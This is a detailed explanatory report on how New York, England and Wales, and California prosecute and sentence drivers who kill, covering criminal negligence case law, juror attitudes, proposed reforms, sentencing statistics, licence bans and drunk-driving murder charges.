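Judges are still dismissing such charges. In April 2026, the Appellate Division, Second Department, relied on *McGrantham* in *People v Zino* to dismiss the homicide and reckless driving counts against a driver accused of fatally hitting a pedestrian in Queens in 2023. The opinion does not describe the driving, so it gives prosecutors little help in telling which cases would survive.

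Sometimes the whole homicide case depends on impairment. Prosecutors said that Christian Saunders was under the influence of marijuana when he hit and killed a man walking on the shoulder of a Manhattan parkway. The jury rejected that claim and acquitted him of vehicular manslaughter, but convicted him of criminally negligent homicide and of leaving the scene. In *People v Saunders* (2025), the Appellate Division, First Department, left the conviction for leaving the scene in place but overturned the homicide conviction, because prosecutors had offered nothing besides the alleged marijuana use that could amount to criminal negligence.

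### The "rule of two"

Police, lawyers and reporters often summarise New York law as a "rule of two", meaning that prosecutors can charge a driver with homicide only if the driver broke two traffic laws at once. McCormick explained that people treat one violation as ordinary negligence and two as criminal. Streetsblog's *Is There Really a “Rule of Two”?* (2012) pointed out that no statute contains the rule.

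The opinions do not state it either, though its origin is easy to see. Haney had sped and run a red light, and the court expressly left open whether either alone would have been enough. The "additional affirmative act" in *Cabrera* also sounds like a second violation, but it need not be one. The court upheld the conviction of one driver who had sped up after his passenger told him to slow down.

Two traffic violations are not always enough to support a homicide charge. Cabrera was speeding, had crossed the centre line and was breaking the terms of his licence, and the court still dismissed the homicide counts. Prosecutors also do not always bring charges in such cases. Streetsblog listed several New York City deaths in which the driver had apparently broken at least two laws and faced no charge for the death. One unlicensed driver ran a red light, and another unlicensed driver was reversing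 up a one-way street.

Prosecutors also do not always need a second violation. An appeal court said so in *People v Senisi* in the 1990s, and another panel repeated it in August 2026, in a case summarised in New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant Was Driving at More Than Twice the Posted Speed Limit* (2026). The driver, Lee, allegedly went through an intersection in a residential area, with a playground on the corner, at well over twice the speed limit and killed another driver. There was evidence that he was showing a friend how the car drove and that he ignored a sign telling drivers to take extra care. The trial judge dismissed the indictment, but the appeal court reinstated it over a dissent. Lee can now stand trial but has not been convicted.

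McCormick preferred to look at the circumstances as a whole. Driving 20 miles per hour over the limit is not usually enough for a charge, she said, but it might be if a street fair had filled the area with pedestrians. Her approach is closer to what the judges say than the rule of two is, but it is harder to apply, and a cautious prosecutor may well prefer to count violations.

### When sober driving is enough

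New York's speeding cases show roughly where carelessness becomes a crime. Most of the cases in the table come from Read's survey of earlier decisions, and none was decided on the basis of alcohol or drugs.

| Case | Speed and place | What else the driver did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haney (1972) | About 52 mph, city street | Ran a red light | Charge reinstated |
| Soto (1978) | Speeding, city street | Drag racing | Conviction upheld |
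| Perry (1987) | About 80 mph in a 55 zone, dark rural road | Nothing the court counted | No criminal negligence |
| Ricardo B. (1989) | 70–90 mph, busy city street | Drag racing, ran a red light | Evidence sufficient |
| Paul V.S. (1990) | 90 mph in a 55 zone | Sped up after a warning, passed cars that police had stopped | Conviction upheld |
| Cabrera (2008) | 70–72 mph in a 55 zone, rural bend | Nothing the majority counted | Homicide counts dismissed |
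| Badke (2008) | 82–87 mph in a 55 zone, main road | Nothing the judge counted | Homicide counts dismissed |
| Cardona (2022) | 74 mph, exit ramp | Steered too late | Conviction vacated |
| Lee (2026) | Over twice the limit, residential area | Showed off, ignored a warning sign | Charge reinstated |

Racing is the clearest way for a sober driver to go from carelessness to crime, because it is deliberate. High speed, even when it is extreme, is a much less reliable basis for prosecution. Steven Badke, another 17-year-old, was driving at 82 miles per hour or more when he hit an oncoming minivan on Long Island. Two friends in his car and a passenger in the minivan died. The judge's opinion, published by FindLaw as *The People of the State of New York v. Steven Badke*, came four months after *Cabrera* and followed it closely. Prosecutors had argued that Badke was cutting class and driving near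 the end of rush hour on a busy road. The judge decided that neither was the kind of risk-creating behaviour that *Cabrera* required, and left only reckless driving and traffic charges.

Haney drove about 30 miles per hour slower than Badke, but he was on a city street with a pedestrian crossing in front of him. The surroundings seem to matter as much as the speed. McCormick said that anyone who drove at 100 miles per hour past a Manhattan courthouse at lunchtime must face a criminal charge, but that the same speed at 3am among empty warehouses would bring much lesser charges.

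Judges apply the same definition outside driving. In 2008 a hunter in upstate New York fired into thick brush at what he thought was the back of a deer's head, without knowing where the rest of his party was, and killed one of them. A jury convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, and the trial judge upheld the verdict. The hunter, like Haney, had done something obviously dangerous, whereas Boutin had only failed to see what was in front of him while driving on a motorway.

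Prolonged phone use is harder to classify than a brief mistake such as a single glance at a phone, because a driver who scrolls for a minute repeatedly chooses not to watch the road. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's guideline on causing death by dangerous driving puts prolonged phone use in its highest category of culpability, along with racing.

### Jurors' sympathy and the lesser offences

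The idea that jurors side with drivers is old in England, and it changed the law there. Until 1956, a driver who killed someone could be charged with manslaughter, which carried a maximum sentence of life, or with an ordinary driving offence that did not include the death. In 1937, a jury at Leicester acquitted a driver of manslaughter but convicted the same driver of dangerous driving. The judge then complained that juries were "terrified" of a manslaughter verdict, according to *Juries in Traffic Cases*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's national archive, Papers Past.

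Those jurors accepted that the driving was dangerous but refused to call it manslaughter. Commercial Motor, a haulage trade magazine, reported in the 1950s that jurors generally baulked at the name of the offence and the possible life sentence, but were quite willing to convict of dangerous driving. Members of Parliament worried that harsher penalties would backfire. One warned, in UK Parliament's *Road Traffic Bill*, that if penalties were "savage", juries and courts would refuse to convict or would impose derisory fines.

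Parliament responded by creating a new offence of causing death by dangerous driving. Prosecutors had to prove the same things as for dangerous driving, and also that someone had died (Commercial Motor, 1956). The magazine thought the jurors' attitude illogical but accepted that Parliament had to deal with it. Lord Roskill, a senior judge, gave the same explanation for the 1956 law in a 1983 case, citing juries' "extreme reluctance" to convict motorists of manslaughter (2 Bedford Row, 2018). By 1960 the maximum sentence was five years (*Road Traffic Act 1960*, 1960).

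Jurors may have been lenient because most of them could imagine making the same mistake. A document published by RoadPeace describes the supposed attitude of the time as "there but for the grace of God go I". Magistrates, who sit without a jury, were also lenient. The Spectator (1959) reported that in 1957 they sent drivers to prison in only 107 of nearly 5,000 sentences for dangerous driving, or about 2%.

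The second English reform created the offence of causing death by careless driving. Until 2008, prosecutors who could not prove dangerous driving usually had to fall back on careless driving, which carried no prison sentence and rarely led to a driving ban, while causing death by dangerous driving almost always led to custody. RoadPeace says Parliament introduced the new offence to fill that gap.

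The 2002 inspection provides rare evidence, beyond prosecutors' impressions, on whether jurors still protect drivers. In its sample of Crown Court cases over fatal crashes, 33.3% of contested trials ended without a conviction on the main charge, compared with 43.2% for all offences nationally. The inspectors concluded that juries were more willing to convict than prosecutors had believed. They thought this mistaken belief might help explain why, in a small number of cases, prosecutors had charged only careless driving when they should have charged causing death by dangerous driving.

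The percentage comes from nine trials. In three of them the jury did not convict on the main charge, but one of those drivers was convicted of a lesser offence, and another was acquitted on a judge's order because the prosecution's evidence had failed. Jurors therefore chose to acquit a driver in only one case. The sample is too small to prove that jurors are tough on drivers, particularly since prosecutors may have brought only their strongest cases, but it does suggest that the claim that jurors are lenient needs better evidence than it usually gets.

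The usual evidence is a list of surprising acquittals. The Cycling Silk (2016), a blog on cycling and the law, described three in England within a few weeks, including that of a lorry driver who ran down an elderly couple in a car park. It said that juries often acquit in such cases in under an hour. Those verdicts may have been wrong, but they don't show how many other juries convicted.

In New York, jurors have sometimes been tougher than judges. Juries convicted Boutin, Cabrera and Saunders of criminally negligent homicide, and appeal judges overturned all three convictions. A jury also convicted Cardona (CounselStack, *People v. Cardona*), but the appeal judges decided that taking an exit ramp at 74 miles per hour showed only "poor judgment" (New York Appellate Digest, 2022). Persuading a jury is therefore not always enough to secure a lasting conviction. These cases cannot show how often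 jurors acquit, because prosecutors cannot appeal against an acquittal and appeal judges see only the drivers whom juries convicted.

### Whether negligence deserves punishment

When New York's judges look for moral blame, they are taking a position in a long argument about whether the state should punish negligence at all. The main objection is that a driver who never thought about a risk, unlike a reckless driver, did not choose to take it. There is therefore no bad choice to condemn, and it is hard to see how the threat of prison could have changed a decision the driver never made. The American scholar Jerome Hall defended this view in a 1963 article, *Negligent Behavior Should Be Excluded from Penal Liability*, which the judges in *Haney* cited in a footnote.

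H.L.A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, had given the best-known reply two years earlier in *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility*. Hart argued that negligent people have failed to do something, such as looking or checking, that most of them could have done, so negligence is not just a blank state of mind. He proposed two questions. Did the person fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal abilities would have taken? Could this particular person, with his or her own abilities, have taken them? Hart thought that if the answer to both is yes, punishment can be fair even though the person never thought about the danger.

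Hart's questions might have produced different results in some of the New York cases. Boutin was presumably capable of seeing flashing lights, and jurors could have decided that a careful driver would have seen them in time. But five witnesses who passed the police car that night thought it was on the shoulder, so perhaps a careful driver could have made a similar mistake. The second question is harder to answer for Cabrera, because he may have lacked the experience to judge the bend but could read the sign recommending 40.

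Prison may not be a sensible response to a moment's inattention, even if Hart is right that punishing negligence can be fair. Almost every driver looks away from the road at some point, nearly always without causing harm. Two drivers can make the same mistake and only one of them kills somebody. The judge in Badke's case said that he had to look at the conduct that caused the crash and ignore its results, "no matter how tragic". Bereaved families often, understandably, find this intolerable. One woman whose sister had died while cycling in New York told Streetsblog that the police would give a driver a ticket for using a phone but not for killing someone.

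Defenders of punishment can also argue that it prevents deaths, which the judges in *Haney* said was the legislators' aim. That would be a good reason to punish even drivers who were only slightly to blame, if the threat of prosecution makes people pay more attention, but the opinion contains no evidence that it does.

### New York's proposed "death by vehicle" offence

Reformers in New York want something between a traffic ticket and a homicide charge. In 2019, Manhattan's district attorney, Cy Vance, and two state senators announced the Vehicular Violence Accountability Act. Streetsblog's *Pols Offer New Law to Hold Reckless Drivers Accountable* reported that drivers had killed 92 pedestrians and 26 cyclists in the city so far that year, and that few of those drivers had faced much punishment. Vance called the existing laws "fundamentally broken".

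The New York State Senate's *Vehicular violence accountability act* (2025) is a bill that would create an offence of "death by vehicle" expressly requiring only ordinary negligence rather than criminal negligence. A driver would be guilty if he or she failed to take reasonable care, committed one of a long list of traffic infractions, and killed someone as a result of that infraction. The offence would be a class A misdemeanour, which carries up to 364 days in jail. Causing serious injury in the same way would be a class B misdemeanour.

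The offence would become "aggravated death by vehicle", a class E felony, if the driver was going at least 20 miles per hour over the limit, committed more than one of the listed infractions, killed more than one person, seriously injured a second victim, or had certain drink-driving records. Legislators would in effect write a rule of two into the statute, though for a lesser offence than homicide.

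Under this change, a sober driver who glances away and hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk would be committing a misdemeanour and could be jailed. Drivers like Cabrera and Pino could face a felony charge because more than one person died. The list of infractions also includes failing to exercise due care, so prosecutors might argue that a single careless act counts as both the negligence and the infraction. Anyone who accepts Hall's objection will think this goes much too far. English law already goes further, at least on paper, by making it an offence to cause death by careless driving.

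A constitutional challenge would probably fail. In *People v Washington* and other cases, defendants charged under New York City's right-of-way law argued that using the civil standard of negligence in a criminal law denied them due process. New York's Court of Appeals rejected that argument in *People v Torres* in 2021.

Passing the bill has been harder. An Assembly version introduced in January 2020 died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Enacts the vehicular violence accountability act* (2020). The current Senate bill, S2114, dates from January 2025. FastDemocracy's *Enacts the "vehicular violence accountability act* (2025) shows that the Transportation Committee approved it that May and sent it to the Codes Committee, but that it was back with Transportation on 7 January 2026. A matching Assembly bill from March 2026 is also in committee, according to LegiList's *Enacts the "vehicular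 violence accountability act* (2026). Neither house appears to have voted on the proposal.

A separate bill to create a felony of vehicular homicide got further. It passed the Senate in June 2025 but not the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Establishes the offense of vehicular homicide* (2025), and returned to a Senate committee in January 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of December 2026.

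## What sentences convicted drivers receive

Most drivers convicted of causing a death in England and Wales go to prison. According to the Ministry of Justice, the proportion has varied between 56% and 68% over the past five years, counting only prison sentences that begin at once (immediate custody). Prison is otherwise rare for motoring offences. In 2025, 95% of all motoring sentences were fines, which averaged £327 for individuals, and about 1% were immediate custody.

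The overall rate combines offences that judges treat very differently. Drivers who kill through careless driving usually avoid prison, but those who kill by driving dangerously, or carelessly while drunk or drugged, are almost always imprisoned.

### Sentences by offence in England and Wales

The figures in the table are for adults and come from the Sentencing Council's statistical bulletin *Motoring offences*. A suspended sentence is a prison sentence that offenders serve only if they break its conditions or offend again. The average terms cover only drivers who went straight to prison and are calculated after any reduction for pleading guilty.

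| Offence | Number sentenced in 2020 | Immediate custody | Suspended sentence | Average prison term | Maximum at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing death by careless driving | About 120 | 31% | 39% | 12 months | 5 years |
| Causing death by careless driving when under the influence | About 20 | 89% | 11% | 4 years 6 months | 14 years |
| Causing death by dangerous driving | About 150 | 93% | 6% | 4 years 7 months | 14 years |
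| Causing death by driving while unlicensed or uninsured | About 20 in 2016–20 | 41% | 50% | 11 months | 2 years |
| Causing serious injury by dangerous driving | About 300 | 67% | 26% | 2 years 2 months | 5 years |
| Causing serious injury by driving while disqualified | About 20 in 2016–20 | 90% | 5% | 21 months | 4 years |
| Dangerous driving | Nearly 3,300 | 49% | 32% | 10 months | 2 years |

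Another 25% of the careless drivers who killed someone received a community order, which can include unpaid work, and 4% were only fined.

Both how badly someone drove and how much harm they caused affect the sentence. Among dangerous drivers who went to prison, the average term was 10 months for the basic offence, 26 months if they had seriously injured someone and 55 months if they had killed someone. But the basic offence of dangerous driving, which does not require any injury, led to prison more often than causing death by careless driving. Killing someone therefore makes prison likely only if the judge also finds a fairly high level of fault.

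These figures are several years old. The pandemic disrupted the courts in 2020, and Parliament has since raised two of the maximum sentences. Courts also handle more of these cases now. They sentenced about 270 people for causing death by dangerous or careless driving in 2020, and there were 380 convictions in 2024, according to an MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Bill Debate* (2025).

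The proportion going to prison does not seem to have changed much, though. In 2020, judges sent 143 dangerous drivers, 37 careless drivers and 17 impaired careless drivers straight to prison for causing deaths, according to the Sentencing Council's *Motoring offences* (2022), a paper for one of the Council's meetings. That is about 68% of everyone sentenced for the three offences, which is at the top of the range the Ministry reports for the years since.

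### Careless driving with and without drink or drugs

Sentences for the two offences of causing death by careless driving are among the official figures that come closest to isolating the effect of impairment. Prosecutors must prove careless driving and a death for both. For the more serious offence, they must also prove that the driver was unfit through drink or drugs, was over a legal limit, or failed to provide a sample or allow its analysis.

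Impairment raised the custody rate for careless drivers from 31% to 89% and the average prison term from 12 months to four and a half years. If we count drivers who avoided prison as receiving zero months, the average sentence was about four months for careless drivers and about four years for impaired ones. An impaired careless driver could expect almost the same sentence as a dangerous driver.

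Drink-driving by itself rarely leads to prison either. Wolcke (2025), in *Driving under the Influence*, found that almost 80% of convictions for driving under the influence between 2020 and 2024 led to a fine, and another 15% to a community order. A driver who kills through carelessness alone will probably avoid prison, but one who does so after drinking will almost certainly go to prison for years.

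Only 19 people were sentenced for the impaired offence in 2020, which weakens the comparison. Seventeen of them went straight to prison. If four more had avoided prison, the custody rate would still have been 68%, more than double the rate for careless driving alone. The average term is less certain because a few unusually long sentences could change it, but Global Highways (2012) also reported a longer average with impairment (4.3 years) than without (1.3 years). The offence was uncommon in earlier years too, with courts jailing between 20 and 40 people a year for it from 2010 to 2015, according to RoadPeace's *Motoring offences and prison* (2017).

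The maximum sentences also differed, at five years for careless drivers and 14 for drunk drivers. Some of the gap therefore reflects Parliament's view of drunk drivers, which judges have to follow. The five-year maximum probably didn't directly limit many sentences, because most of the careless drivers who were jailed received a year or less, but the people who write sentencing guidelines take the maximum into account.

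Drunk drivers may also have made worse mistakes or had worse records than the other group, which would exaggerate the effect of impairment. But prosecutors can charge the worst drunk drivers with causing death by dangerous driving, which removes them from the comparison. Some drivers convicted only of careless driving may also have been drunk, but the police couldn't prove it. Both would make the effect look smaller than it is.

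The difference is at least partly deliberate. In the 2022 paper, a Sentencing Council official proposed starting points for drivers just over the alcohol limit that were three times those for careless driving alone, to reflect the "very large discrepancy" in existing sentences. The proposed increase was much greater for drivers at about twice the limit or more. For the least serious carelessness, such as a momentary lapse, the starting point was 26 weeks for a sober driver and six years for a driver at that alcohol level.

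### How a judge works out a sentence

English judges sentence drivers in a set order. They first decide how blameworthy the driving was, which determines the starting point in the guideline. They then raise or lower the sentence for aggravating and mitigating factors, and reduce it if the driver pleaded guilty. Two appeals from 2026 show how much the sentence depends on the first decision.

Zakariya Navid, 23, was driving at 56 to 58 miles per hour, almost double the limit, on a wet city-centre road at night when he hit and killed Vasile Predoiu, a 66-year-old pedestrian who had paused in the middle of the road. Predoiu had been in Navid's line of sight for seven seconds, but Navid did not see him. Navid drove on through a red light, then stopped and sent his passenger back to look. When he learned that he had hit a pedestrian, he drove home and tried to buy backdated insurance before returning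 to the scene. He later pleaded guilty to causing death by careless driving and to causing death while uninsured.

The guideline for careless driving has three levels of culpability. Driving too fast for the conditions normally belongs in the middle level, which has a starting point of one year. In *R v Zakatiya Navid* (2026), the sentencing judge put Navid in the highest level, with a starting point of two years, because his speed brought the driving close to dangerous. The Court of Appeal judges agreed, and thought the aggravating factors could have justified raising the sentence to around three years. These included driving away, lying to the police, having no insurance and blaming the victim.

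Navid also had considerable mitigation, including his immaturity, his mental health and his lack of previous convictions. The appeal judges reduced the term to about 26 months because of this, then took off 15% because he had pleaded guilty in the week before his trial. That left 22 months, four fewer than the original sentence. They could have suspended a sentence that short, but refused because of his speed and what he did after the crash.

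Jack Garwell, by contrast, was sober and did not leave the scene. In January 2024 he tried to overtake three vehicles on an unlit road near Doncaster, at 76 to 88 mph in a 60 mph zone. He hit an oncoming motorcycle and killed Alexander Anderson, who had turned 20 that day. Garwell pleaded guilty at the first opportunity to causing death by dangerous driving, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years.

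In *R v Jack Garwell* (2026), the Solicitor General, a government law officer, asked the Court of Appeal to increase Garwell's sentence. The trial judge had put the driving in the middle category, where the starting point is six years. The appeal judges decided it was plainly in the highest, where the starting point is 12, because Garwell had deliberately overtaken without being able to tell whether the road was clear. They took three years off for mitigation, including remorse and autism, and a third off for his early guilty plea.

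| Stage | Navid, careless driving | Garwell, dangerous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 years | 12 years |
| After aggravating factors | Around 3 years | 12 years |
| After mitigation | About 26 months | About 9 years |
| Reduction for guilty plea | 15% | One-third |
| Final sentence | 22 months | 6 years |
| Driving ban | 2 years 11 months | 8 years |

Garwell's sentence was more than three times as long as Navid's, even though he behaved much better after the crash and pleaded guilty sooner. The difference is almost entirely because they were convicted of different offences. The appeal judges thought Navid's driving fell just short of dangerous. If prosecutors had charged him with dangerous driving and proved it, his speed could have counted towards the highest category, which has a starting point of 12 years instead of two. A judge could also have decided that the driving was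 only just dangerous, which has a starting point of three years. Either way, the prosecutor's choice of charge had a large influence on the sentence before the judge considered anything else.

### Longer maximum sentences since 2022

In 2022, Parliament raised the maximum sentence from 14 years to life for drivers who kill by dangerous driving or by careless driving while under the influence. Kyd (2024) writes in *Dangerous Driving, Deterrence, Disqualification and a missed opportunity to address Destructive Behaviour* that the change followed years of campaigning by victims' and road safety groups.

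Few sentences had been close to the old maximum of 14 years. According to the 2022 Sentencing Council paper, only 22 of the 143 dangerous drivers jailed for causing a death in 2020 received more than ten years, before any reduction for a guilty plea. The maximum mattered more when one driver killed several people. Judges normally make the sentences for deaths in the same crash run at the same time, so the total could not easily exceed 14 years. At least one judge had complained about this.

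The new maximum has probably had more effect through the 2023 guidelines that followed it. The 12-year starting point in Garwell's case is nearly double the 2020 average of 6.3 years before reductions for guilty pleas, although the middle starting point of six years is close to that average. Sentencing Council's *Motoring offences* (2023) estimated that the guideline for causing death by dangerous driving could require up to about 300 more prison places. About 100 of those were due to a separate change that made offenders serve two-thirds of any sentence longer than seven years.

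The custody rate is a poor measure of this change's effect because nearly all drivers convicted of causing death by dangerous driving already went to prison. Tougher sentencing would mostly lengthen their terms.

### The Sentencing Act 2026

Parliament has allowed longer sentences for the worst drivers, but it has also made it easier for others to avoid prison. Since 22 March 2026, judges have been able to suspend sentences of up to three years, rather than two, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's article *The impact of extending suspended sentence eligibility on serious driving offences* (2026). For up to three years, the offender can still be made to serve the suspended sentence.

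The Act also creates a presumption that judges will suspend any prison sentence of 12 months or less unless there are exceptional circumstances. This may matter more to careless drivers than the three-year limit. In 2020, 73% of careless drivers jailed for causing a death received a year or less. If judges had suspended all of those sentences, about 8% of careless drivers who killed would have gone straight to prison, instead of 31%. Some cases would no doubt have counted as exceptional, so the fall would have been smaller.

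Clyde & Co expects the three-year limit to help moderately culpable drivers and some at the lower end of dangerous driving. It thinks prison will remain inevitable for those who kill while drunk or drugged, because their sentences are usually well above three years. That may be too confident, since nearly half of the impaired careless drivers jailed in 2020 received between two and four years, and some of those terms may have been short enough to suspend under the new rule. However, sentences for impaired drivers may have risen since then.

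A driver who is eligible for a suspended sentence may still go to prison. Navid's original 26 months was too long to suspend under the old rule, and his lawyer argued on appeal that it should have been shorter and suspended. The judges shortened the sentence but did not suspend it. Bereaved families may well object if more drivers who kill avoid prison. The argument for the change is that a careless driver with no record is seldom much danger to the public, and that a driving ban can deal with most of the risk.

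Careless drivers who kill can also avoid prison in other countries. Scotland has no suspended sentences, but a driver who causes death by careless driving will probably receive a ban and unpaid work rather than prison, according to a separate article by Clyde & Co. Germany has no special offence for careless drivers who kill, so prosecutors use the general offence of negligent killing in section 222 of the Criminal Code, which is punishable by a fine or up to five years in prison.

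### Whether the victim's identity affects the sentence

Drivers who kill strangers don't choose their victims, so if judges set sentences only to deter bad driving and keep dangerous people off the road, the victim's sex or race should not affect the sentence. Glaeser and Sacerdote (2000) tested this prediction with American court records in *The Determinants of Punishment*.

One study used a national sample of homicide cases from prosecutors' files in 33 large urban counties, which included 142 vehicular homicides. After allowing for the driver's age, sex, race, income and history of violence, it reported that drivers who killed women received sentences 56% longer than drivers who killed men, and that drivers who killed Black victims received sentences 53% shorter than other drivers.

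Those percentages are differences in logarithms, which are close to actual percentage differences only when they are small. Converted to actual percentages, the sentences were about 75% longer for killing a woman and 41% shorter for killing a Black victim. Before any statistical adjustment, men charged with killing a woman received an average of 10.1 years, and men charged with killing a man received an average of five. However, only 25 of the cases involved a man who had killed a woman, and the sentences in those cases varied enormously.

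The victims also cannot all be treated as random, because in 86 of the 134 cases usable for the main comparison, the victim was a passenger in the driver's own car, and people do not choose their passengers at random. When Glaeser and Sacerdote looked only at the other 48 cases, in which the victim was a pedestrian or in another car, the effect of the victim's sex was even larger, but the effect of race shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In 46 cases from Alabama, they again found a clear effect for sex and none for race. The finding about women is therefore better supported than the finding about race, although samples this small could easily miss a real racial difference.

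Glaeser and Sacerdote concluded that sentences partly reflect a "taste for vengeance", which is stronger when the victim seems more innocent. Sentences were also shorter when the victim had a record of violence, which fits that explanation. But the results could instead be due to prejudice about whose life matters, or to details missing from the data, such as how drunk the driver was. They also fit poorly with the principle of retribution, under which equally blameworthy drivers should receive equal sentences, whoever died.

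The study is evidence against the idea that sentences serve only to prevent future harm, but it cannot show whether people want punishment when nobody is clearly to blame. Every case had a defendant charged with homicide, and most involved drink, drugs or reckless driving. The paper dates from 2000 and the national cases from the late 1980s, so its results are not a reliable estimate of how large these differences are today.

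Even these drivers received much shorter sentences than other killers. The average for vehicular homicide was 5.6 years, compared with 12.7 years for all homicides in the national sample.

### What happens to driving licences

A driving ban seems an obvious penalty for killing someone through bad driving, and it costs the state far less than prison. In England and Wales a ban is compulsory for the main offences of causing death by driving, but lifetime bans are rare. *Cleared to kill*, a report by the think tank Onward, found that only two of the 202 people found guilty of causing death by dangerous driving in the year to June 2024 received one. In October 2025 the MP Ben Obese-Jecty proposed lifetime bans for everyone convicted of causing death by dangerous or careless driving.

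In California, many drivers accused of killing someone can still drive legally. CalMatters, a non-profit news site, asked all 58 of the state's district attorneys for their vehicular manslaughter cases from 2019 to early 2024, and 57 provided them. Reporters read court files around the state and obtained official driving records for more than 2,600 defendants. Nearly 40% of these defendants, or about 1,000 people, had a valid licence.

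This is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because the records cover everyone who was charged, including people still awaiting trial, and some of the others had lost their licences and then regained them. State law requires a three-year loss of driving privileges after a conviction for felony vehicular manslaughter, so someone convicted in 2020 could have been driving legally again by 2024.

Drivers who were careless but not grossly negligent are usually convicted of a misdemeanour, and most misdemeanour convictions do not carry a compulsory licence suspension. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a licence on its own initiative, but often does not. CalMatters found nearly 200 drivers with valid licences whose records showed a misdemeanour manslaughter conviction and no suspension. One was Ramon Pacheco, a truck driver who received probation after he made a U-turn in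 front of a motorcycle and killed its 29-year-old rider.

Hundreds of other convictions were missing from the driving records. In one case, a man drove through a stop sign at more than 100 miles per hour and killed another driver. He pleaded no contest to felony manslaughter in March 2024, and the department issued him a new licence a month later.

About 400 of the defendants, or 15%, had received a ticket or been in another crash since the fatal one. The records do not show who was at fault in the later crashes, but some of the drivers killed again. A lorry driver killed a motorcyclist in 2021 while on the wrong side of the road. Less than a year later, he still had a valid licence when he drove into slow-moving traffic and killed a woman.

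Suspending a licence can leave a family without income, and it does not always stop the person from driving. Joshua Daugherty received 180 days in custody after a passenger died in a crash in 2009, and a year in jail after his girlfriend died in a similar crash in 2020. Two months after the second conviction, before he had reported to jail, police caught him driving while suspended. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave him a new licence in July 2024. A department spokesman told CalMatters that the state has no process for revoking a licence permanently.

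## Why drunk drivers are punished more severely

There are four common explanations for the much longer sentences that judges give drunk drivers who kill. Drunk drivers knowingly took a risk before they set off. They are far more likely than sober drivers to kill someone. A blood or breath test makes their guilt easier to prove. And campaigners, many of them bereaved parents, persuaded legislators and the public to stop tolerating drunk driving.

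Each of these explanations is partly right. The test helps explain why prosecutors win so many of these cases, and the campaigns help explain why penalties rose when they did. The driver's choice does more to explain the long sentences. A driver who drinks and then drives has usually made a decision that a judge can condemn, while hardly anyone decides to be careless.

### The decision to drink and drive

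California's judges have extended this argument to murder. In January 1979, Robert Watson drank a lot of beer in a bar in Redding. About an hour and a half after leaving, he ran a red light and skidded to a stop in the intersection, just missing another car. He drove off at high speed and hit a Toyota at another intersection, killing the driver and her six-year-old daughter. Experts calculated from the skid marks that he had been driving at 84 miles per hour before he braked, where the limit was 35. Half an hour after the crash, his BAC was .23.

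Prosecutors charged Watson with second-degree murder as well as vehicular manslaughter. A magistrate and then a trial judge rejected the murder charge, but the California Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to two in *People v. Watson* (1981). Watson had argued that legislators meant the vehicular manslaughter law to cover all killings by drivers. The majority answered that gross negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, whereas implied malice depends on what the driver actually knew.

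The judges had to infer what Watson knew from what he did. He had driven to the bar, so he must have known that he would have to drive later. They presumed he knew drunk driving was dangerous. He had nearly hit one car and then sped up again. Even his late braking suggested to them that he understood the risk.

Chief Justice Rose Bird, dissenting, thought this fell far short of murder. She argued that Watson's state of mind when he drove to the bar revealed little about his state of mind hours later, and a crime normally requires the guilty act and the guilty state of mind to occur at the same time. People typically intend to drink without getting drunk, and alcohol then distorts their judgement of whether they can drive. Watson's drunkenness might therefore show that he did not appreciate the danger, and his braking might show that he was trying not to hurt anyone. A witness had also estimated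 his speed at only 55 to 60 mph and thought the light was green.

Bird had a point that Watson's drunkenness could count for him as well as against him. The best reply is that people are responsible for getting too drunk to judge the danger if they knew, while sober, that they would be driving. This is convincing for someone who drives to a bar for a night of heavy drinking, but less so for someone who meant to take a taxi and changed their mind after five drinks, because they were already drunk when they decided to drive.

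The law has since become stricter toward drunk drivers. In *People v. Whitfield* (1994), the California Supreme Court upheld a drunk driver's murder conviction but held that jurors could consider intoxication when deciding whether a driver had malice, including implied malice. Legislators changed the rule the following year, so defendants can no longer use their own drunkenness to argue that they lacked implied malice.

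Bird also predicted that anyone who drove to a party, had a few drinks and caused a fatal crash on the way home could face a murder charge. The majority said they would "neither contemplate nor encourage" routine murder charges, and later judges have generally looked for evidence beyond the drinking itself. Lexplug's *People v. Talamantes*, a summary of a 1992 appeal, lists four kinds: a high BAC, an intention to drive formed before drinking, knowledge of the dangers, and highly dangerous driving.

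The charge is common enough to have an informal name, "Watson murder", which the California Court of Appeal used in a recent opinion. Much depends on which charges the prosecutor brings, as the same opinion shows. Gross vehicular manslaughter while intoxicated is not a "lesser included offence" of murder, so if prosecutors charge only murder, jurors generally cannot convict the driver of that form of manslaughter as a compromise.

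### The warning given to convicted drunk drivers

Prosecutors in these cases still have to prove that the driver knew the danger. They usually rely on the Watson advisement, a formal warning that California judges give to people convicted of driving under the influence (DUI). Judges warn them that drunk driving is extremely dangerous to human life and that they could be charged with murder if they do it again and kill someone. According to CalMatters, judges typically read the warning into the court record or have the driver sign a form.

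The warning is not essential to a murder charge, since the judges in Watson's case inferred his knowledge without mentioning one, but in practice its absence can rule out the charge. In April 2022, Zdeineb Juarez Calderon drove drunk through a stop sign in Fresno County and hit a dump truck, killing its driver, Jeffrey Nazaroff. Police had arrested her two months earlier for allegedly driving drunk into a signpost, but she had not yet been convicted over that crash, so no judge had warned her. Prosecutors told Nazaroff's son that the most serious charge they could bring was vehicular manslaughter. She received a ten-year sentence in January 2024, and CalMatters reported that she would be eligible for release in December 2025.

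If the allegation about the signpost was true, Juarez Calderon had better reason than most people to know that she was dangerous when drunk. A signed form adds little to that knowledge but is much easier to show to a jury.

### What a blood or breath test replaces

Until breathalysers appeared in the mid-1950s, American police relied mainly on roadside sobriety tests and their own experience (Hansen 2015, *Punishment and Deterrence*). At first, a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) reading was only evidence that the driver was impaired. California courts presumed that a driver with a BAC of .10 or more was under the influence, but the driver could try to prove otherwise. From January 1982, driving with a BAC at or above that level was an offence in itself, even if the driver believed, perhaps correctly, that they were unimpaired.

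Legislators have used the same measurement to make homicide easier to prove. In New York, proof that a drunk driver caused the death can replace the proof of criminal negligence that was missing in the cases against Cabrera and McGrantham. The defence can still try to show that the drinking did not lead to the fatal driving.

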